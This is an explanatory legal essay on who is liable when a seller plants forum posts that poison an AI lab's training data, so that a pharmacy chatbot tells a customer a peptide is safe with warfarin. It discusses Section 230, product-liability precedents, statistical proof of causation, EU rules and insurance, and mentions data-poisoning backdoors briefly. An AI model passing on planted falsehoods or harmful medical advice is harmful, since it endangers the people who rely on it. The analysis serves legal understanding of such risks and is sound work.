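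Section 230 protects a platform less when the platform has made a promise. The 2009 Yahoo case is one example. Another is *Calise v. Meta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not bar claims that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against scam advertisements. The lab could use this reasoning if Reddit had promised to report banned accounts and didn't. The injured customer probably couldn't, because he isn't a party to the licence, and companies often include a clause that stops outsiders from enforcing it.

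Section 230 also doesn't cover information a platform creates itself. If Reddit attached a "verified human" label to accounts it had never checked, the label would be Reddit's own statement.

Without a contract, the lab could try to sue Reddit for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. But under the economic loss rule, a person who suffers only financial harm from someone else's carelessness generally can't recover it unless a contract says so. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses that had lost customers when residents moved away from a huge gas leak nearby. The cost of retraining a model and the pharmacy's lost sales are the same kind of loss. The rule doesn't affect the customer, because his bleeding is a physical injury.

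An exception applies to companies that carelessly supply false information to guide a particular client's business decisions. It might cover a wrong "verified human" label, but probably not an ordinary user's post, since Reddit never vouched for the post.

### Mushrooms and mountains

American courts hold sellers of defective products strictly liable, which means an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The customer would have a much easier case if the posts, or the chatbot's answer, counted as a product.

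Two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, and they sued the publisher under product liability law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and ink may be. The judges feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing knowledge. They also found that the publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm, had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

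The mushroom hunters had compared their encyclopedia to the charts that pilots use to land in poor visibility, which several courts had treated as products. One such case, the California Court of Appeal's *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985), involved a plane crash where the chart had left out the highest ground near the airport. The judges in the mushroom case replied that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be like a compass.

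*Brocklesby v. United States* (9th Cir. 1985) is the chart case closest to a data feed. In September 1973, a cargo plane approaching Cold Bay, Alaska, flew into a mountain, killing all six people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration had designed the approach and published it as a table of courses and altitudes, which Jeppesen, a private company, had turned into a chart. A jury awarded $11.63 million against Jeppesen, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. Jeppesen argued that it had no control over the government's procedure, but the court found that the company had "both the ability to detect an error and a mechanism for seeking corrections".

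A judge later found that Jeppesen's own omission was one of two causes, although lawyers often cite the case as one in which a company had to pay for an error in someone else's data. The finding came in *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*, a U.S. Claims Court case over how much of the judgment the government should cover. The government had agreed to indemnify Jeppesen for whatever part was due to the FAA's design. An FAA employee had included a route with a minimum altitude of 8,000 feet, which would have kept the plane above the mountain, but a superior had deleted it. Jeppesen had also left a warning off its chart that a radio beacon was unreliable at low altitudes, which the government had published in a separate booklet. Under Jeppesen's own manual, staff were supposed to check the FAA's data, but its president testified that nobody had compared the procedure with the published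 warnings.

In the peptide case, the platform roughly corresponds to the FAA and the lab to Jeppesen. A lab that receives ban notices can use them to detect errors and seek corrections. If the lab received a notice in March naming the peptide seller's accounts, then trained on their posts in April, the notice would be equivalent to the booklet Jeppesen didn't check.

The comparison is limited because Jeppesen worked from one official source in a fixed format, whereas a forum contains millions of opinions that nobody expects to be correct. A planted post about warfarin is much closer to a page of the mushroom encyclopedia than to a table of altitudes, so the platform would probably win on this point. The chatbot's answer is harder to classify. A program that checks two drugs against each other and returns "safe" or "unsafe" resembles a compass, but a general chatbot that discusses warfarin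 in paragraphs has features of both the compass and the encyclopedia.

### The lab that trained on them

The most important American ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed most of the case to proceed. It treated the app as a product where her claims concerned specific design features, as the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

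That was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and the case later settled. By August 2026, no American appeals court had decided whether a generated answer is a product, according to the newsletter writer scenarica in *The Warning Label*. A California court is now handling twelve suits against OpenAI together as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service".

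The Florida judge also let the mother sue Google as the maker of a component. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations behind that ruling, including that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The peptide customer might use the ruling against the lab if the pharmacy's chatbot counted as the finished product. It would help him less against Reddit, which delivers text and takes no part in building the model.

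If the lab's model is a product, the customer has to identify a defect in it. He could argue that the lack of a quarantine or a better filter was a design defect, but he would have to show that the alternative was feasible and would have stopped these posts. He might have a stronger argument if he compared the poison to glass in a jar of food, which is a manufacturing defect that the maker is liable for however careful it was. Scenarica argues that chatbots can't have manufacturing defects because no specification exists for any particular answer. A poisoned model may be an exception if the lab's own rules for its training data excluded covert advertising, because the finished product then departs from the lab's plan.

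One of the lab's several defences is Section 230, which is a stronger defence when the falsehood came from a planted post than when the chatbot made an ordinary error. *Large Libel Models*, a paper on defamation by AI, argues that a company loses the protection when its program generates accusations from text that contained none. Volokh and Bambauer, two law professors, likewise argue that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. In the peptide case, however, the falsehood was in the training text, and the lab could say that its model only passed on what the seller wrote. The customer would reply that the model composed a new answer, addressed it to him and removed every sign that it came from an anonymous post.

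Courts have begun to favour that reply. In March 2026 a federal court in California indicated that Section 230 might not protect Meta from claims over advertisements its AI tools helped produce, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter report. In June a Munich court held Google responsible for an AI Overview (the summary above its search results) that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court called the summaries "independent, new, and substantive statements", according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. But Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* reports that the court relied partly on the false statements being absent from the underlying search results, whereas false statements from planted posts would appear there. Google plans to appeal.

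Warnings are another defence. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. The court counted in OpenAI's favour that it had warned users about errors and that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. The peptide customer, by contrast, believed his answer and acted on it. OpenAI has also responded to Winters by pointing to terms that tell users not to rely on ChatGPT alone for medical guidance.

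Finally, the lab can blame the seller and argue that it couldn't have foreseen the poisoning. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI makes a similar argument in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. A lab would have trouble claiming that poisoning in general was unforeseeable, because Anthropic helped run the experiment in which 250 documents were enough for a backdoor, and security agencies have published advice on the problem. A jury could find that planted posts were foreseeable in general, even if this seller's were not.

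State governments can sue without an injured customer. Eight attorneys general did so separately on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas has also sued under its consumer-protection laws, alleging that a chatbot often gives harmful advice (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

### The pharmacy that put the chatbot on its website

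The pharmacy is the easiest company to sue, because it dealt with the customer directly and people expect a pharmacy to know about warfarin. It could have connected the chatbot to a drug-interaction database or sent questions about blood thinners to a pharmacist. Doing neither looks like ordinary negligence, which the customer could argue without proving where the false claim came from.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small Canadian case from 2024, the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. An American court isn't bound by the decision but would probably take a similar view of a pharmacy that disowned advice on its own website.

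The pharmacy might also invoke Section 230. The lab's model wrote the answer, so the pharmacy could claim that another company provided the information. That argument would be weaker if the pharmacy had written instructions telling the model how to answer health questions, because it would have helped create the answer.

Drug makers often avoid liability because they warned the doctor, who then judged whether the patient should take the drug. A chatbot answers the patient directly, without a doctor's review. Having a pharmacist approve each answer might restore that protection for the AI lab, but would expose the pharmacy to more liability.

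Suppose a California jury finds everyone negligent except the platform, and assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the seller, 20 per cent to the lab and 10 per cent to the pharmacy. The seller has disappeared. In an ordinary negligence case in California, the customer can collect all his financial losses from any responsible defendant, but each pays only its own share of his pain and suffering:

financial losses = $1,200,000

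lab's share of pain and suffering = 20% × $800,000 = $160,000

pharmacy's share = 10% × $800,000 = $80,000

He receives $1.44 million and loses the seller's $560,000.

### Proving that the posts caused the answer

The customer has to show that the seller planted the posts, that the lab trained on them, that they led to the answer, and that he took the peptide because of it. If the chatbot had looked up one of the posts while answering, a saved log with the citation would settle most of this. Training leaves no record linking an answer to a particular post. A signed record from the feed can prove that the lab received a post, but not what the model learned from it.

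Chatbots sometimes give bad medical advice without any poisoning. American civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not, and in cases about toxic chemicals they often compare the rate of illness with and without exposure. The same method could work here. If p₁ is the share of dangerous answers from the poisoned model and p₀ the share from an identical model trained without the posts, the chance that the posts were responsible for a given dangerous answer is roughly

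(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The customer succeeds on this point only if the poisoned model gives the dangerous answer more than twice as often as the clean one. If the poisoned model gives it 60 times in 1,000 and the clean model 20 times, the poisoning accounts for 40 of the 60, or 67 per cent, and he succeeds. If the clean model gives it 40 times, the poisoning accounts for 20 of the 60, or 33 per cent, and he fails, even though the posts raised the rate of dangerous answers by half.

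Measuring the clean rate properly means training another model, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. One run might not be enough, because in Hu and colleagues' experiments the same poison worked far better in one training run than in another. Experts could train small models instead, but the lab would dispute whether they behave like the large one. Influence scores cost less but become unreliable when many posts repeat one claim, as planted posts usually do.

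Several sellers of the same peptide may also have planted posts independently. Each could then argue, perhaps correctly, that the harm would have happened without its posts. Courts can instead ask whether each seller's posts were a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman seek damages from several makers of a harmful drug in proportion to their market shares, because she couldn't identify whose pills her mother had taken. A court could in principle divide responsibility by each seller's share of the planted posts, but judges have rarely extended *Sindell* to other products.

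The lab holds most of the evidence, including its training records and its logs of the model's answers to other users about warfarin. Scenarica predicts that disputes over medical advice will depend on such logs, because a single answer shows little about how often a model gives dangerous ones.

### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes several of these questions easier for an injured person. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released before then stays under the 1985 rules unless an update or continued learning changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

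The lab could still argue that the customer's complaint is about information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product, giving the content of media files and e-books as examples. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in a similar case, *Krone-Verlag* (2021), that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The customer would answer that he is complaining about software that malfunctioned. No court has yet decided which description fits a chatbot.

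The directive also covers "related services", digital services connected to a product so closely that the product couldn't perform one of its functions without them. The preamble's examples include a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, which couldn't route drivers around a jam without it. A training feed probably isn't a related service, because a finished model would go on answering questions as before if Reddit stopped its feed. A feed that a chatbot searches for current answers fits the definition much better.

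Training text might instead be a "component", which can be any intangible item that a manufacturer integrates into a product. The argument for this is that the lab chose to put the text into its model, and the text shaped the weights. The argument against is that the platform supplied information, and the finished model doesn't contain the posts the way a car contains its brakes. The platform could also argue that the lab's design caused the fault, which is a defence available to component makers. That defence might well succeed if the lab had trained on unfiltered posts within an hour of receiving them.

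The rule about other people's wrongdoing matters more for the lab. A manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. With the same $2 million loss, the lab would owe the European customer all the damages national law allows for his injuries, including the share a California jury would assign to the vanished seller. The lab could then try to recover money from the seller or the platform. Its terms of use couldn't exclude the customer's claim.

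Courts can order the lab to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the lab then has to disprove it. That could spare the customer the cost of training a second model. The lab may avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can limit this defence. The directive protects only people, so the lab couldn't use it to recover its retraining costs from the platform.

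The 27 member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, a customer generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, although judges have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Before relying on these rights, he would have to check whether his country's law was in force when the lab released the model. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims against AI companies, so that won't help him.

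### Who has to be told

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning, requiring high-risk AI systems to have suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. The pharmacy's chatbot might fall into the second group if the pharmacy offers it for deciding on treatment.

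Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had separate duties to protect those models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The table compares their reporting duty with those in two American states.

| Law | What a lab must report | Deadline | Would the customer's injury count? |
|---|---|---|---|
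| EU AI Act, largest models | Serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health | Without undue delay; a voluntary code allows up to 15 days for an injury of this kind | Probably, once the lab suspects a link to its model |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours | Probably not |

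California's list includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert help with weapons or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so bad advice about warfarin wouldn't qualify even if it injured 60 people.

The list also includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. The seller's posts changed the weights, and the lab never agreed to be manipulated. But the lab chose the text and ran the training itself, and would say that it had authorised every change. The provision seems to be aimed at intruders, so a regulator could make a stronger case if someone had broken into the delivery system and inserted the text. If a backdoor was triggered and an agent then injured someone, the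 regulator might also call this a "loss of control" of the model, which is another item on the list.

A lab that discovers a compromised feed before anyone is hurt probably has no duty to report it under either state law. Other labs may be training on the same posts and may not find out unless the platform warns them.

### Insurance

A general liability policy normally pays when a business injures someone. Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which introduced three optional clauses on 1 January 2026 that exclude harm from generative AI. Scenarica reports that ISO's forms underlie about 82 per cent of US commercial liability insurance, but that figure doesn't measure how many policies now exclude AI.

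Some insurers sell cover for poisoning itself. In 2024, AXA XL introduced an addition to its cyber insurance that covers data poisoning, among other events, for companies that build their own generative models. Cyber policies mostly pay for the policyholder's own costs, such as investigating an attack and restoring data, so a policy might help pay for a lab to retrain its model, but they commonly exclude bodily injury.

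A lab with both kinds of policy could therefore still have no cover for the customer's bleeding, because its general policy excludes AI and its cyber policy excludes injuries. Specialist AI liability insurance exists, including some through Lloyd's of London, but Scenarica describes the amount available as tiny compared with the industry's spending. The pharmacy may be better off if its professional insurance covers advice from its staff and doesn't exclude advice from software. The seller's insurer would almost certainly refuse to pay, since liability policies don't normally cover deliberate fraud.
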